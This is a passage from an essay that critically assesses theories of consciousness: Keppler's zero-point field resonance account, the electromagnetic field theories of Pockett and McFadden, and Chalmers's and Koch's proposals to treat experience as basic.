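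In *Cosmopsychism and Consciousness Research* (2020), Keppler and Itay Shani treat the field as a single consciousness that exists everywhere and from which individual experiences come, so they don't have to build a mind out of smaller ones. The field also offers plenty of basic qualities, since its modes cover a vast range of frequencies, whereas an electron has only a few properties, such as mass and charge. But Keppler doesn't say which mode goes with which shade.

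Keppler's main objection to other field theories is that they distinguish conscious fields from unconscious ones arbitrarily. Pockett requires a certain layered pattern and McFadden requires an influence on action, and Keppler asks why any such condition should make the difference. The same question applies to his own condition, which is that modes lock together. Locking makes the field more orderly, but it isn't clear why order should turn a possible experience into an actual one.

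The physics is speculative too. At 40 cycles per second, a typical gamma frequency, the energy of a mode is about 300 billion times smaller than the typical thermal energy at body temperature, so the zero-point field could hardly drive gamma rhythms directly. Keppler relies instead on the much higher frequencies at which molecules change their energy levels. *Macroscopic quantum effects in the brain* (Keppler, 2025) places the coupling in the cortex's tiny columns of cells, where the field would resonate with glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. A scene that involves much of the cortex would need many of these columns, so something would still have to unite their contributions.

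Keppler argues that classical physics can't explain how activity across the brain becomes coordinated so quickly. But many systems synchronize through ordinary interactions. According to Hunt and Schooler, the mathematician Steven Strogatz and his colleagues explained how fireflies flash in sync by modelling them as internal oscillators that adjust to their neighbours. Neurons linked by synapses can also synchronize in computer models that don't include a zero-point field.

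*Toward a true understanding of consciousness* (April 2026) acknowledges that the coupling still needs empirical support. It cites experiments in rodent brains in which glutamate led to faint light emissions, as the theory predicts. However, glutamate also makes neurons more active, and active cells emit faint light anyway through their chemical reactions. The emissions could be better evidence if their energies matched values that the theory had specified beforehand. Keppler also proposes suppressing the resonance with conducting plates. If a person then lost an experience, this would show that the resonance mattered, but not that the zero-point field has an inner side.

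### Postulating experience as basic

Chalmers defends the idea that experience might be basic by comparing it to electric charge. Nineteenth-century physicists couldn't explain electromagnetism in terms of mechanics, so they accepted charge and electromagnetic forces as basic too. He thinks scientists may have to do the same for experience and look for psychophysical laws, which would connect it to physical processes. In a passage that Hunt and Schooler quote, he says such laws would let us infer from a system's physical facts what kind of experience it has, if any.

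This kind of theory is legitimate because explanations have to stop somewhere. Hales and Ericson observe that Newton's second law does not explain why force equals mass times acceleration. Anyone who demands a reason for every law would have to reject physics too.

But even a basic law has to lead to new predictions. Newton explained the fall of an apple by stating how strongly all masses attract one another, not only that they do. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as the apple is, so by his law its acceleration towards the Earth should be about 3,600 times smaller, and it is. The claim that everything has a little experience gives no amounts and leads to no new predictions about the Moon, an electron or a brain.

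Hunt and Schooler quote a similar comparison from Koch, who wrote in 2014 that charge doesn't emerge from uncharged matter and that consciousness is basic in the same way. But he also describes consciousness as a property of complex entities. A basic law that applied only to complex systems would have to specify precisely which ones. Physicists have never needed to do this for charge, because a single electron has it.

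Sanfey (2026), in *Conscious simultaneity with continuous motion*, objects that resonance theories struggle to explain what subjectivity does unless they assume panpsychism or an endless nesting of fields. In his view, the function of consciousness is to let a brain bring earlier and later moments together in a single "now", because an instant with no duration can't contain change. Brains do have to combine information over time to follow a moving object, but explaining how they do so is one of Chalmers's easy problems. Identifying the mechanism would leave open why its operation feels like anything.

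Jones and Hunt, who propose field theories themselves, conclude that the two leading field theories, Pockett's and McFadden's, are in the same position as standard neuroscience on the hard problem. Jones thinks his own view does better because it doesn't try to derive experience from anything else. It avoids the derivation by assuming that experience was there from the start, but a theory about neurons could make the same assumption.

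Accepting a basic law would also not settle whether the field matters. Chalmers himself proposed that systems with the same detailed functional organization have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. On that principle, a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious even if its electromagnetic field were completely different. McFadden thinks the copy would need the brain's field as well. Both start from the idea that information has an inner aspect, but they disagree about which physical systems have the kind of information that makes a mind.
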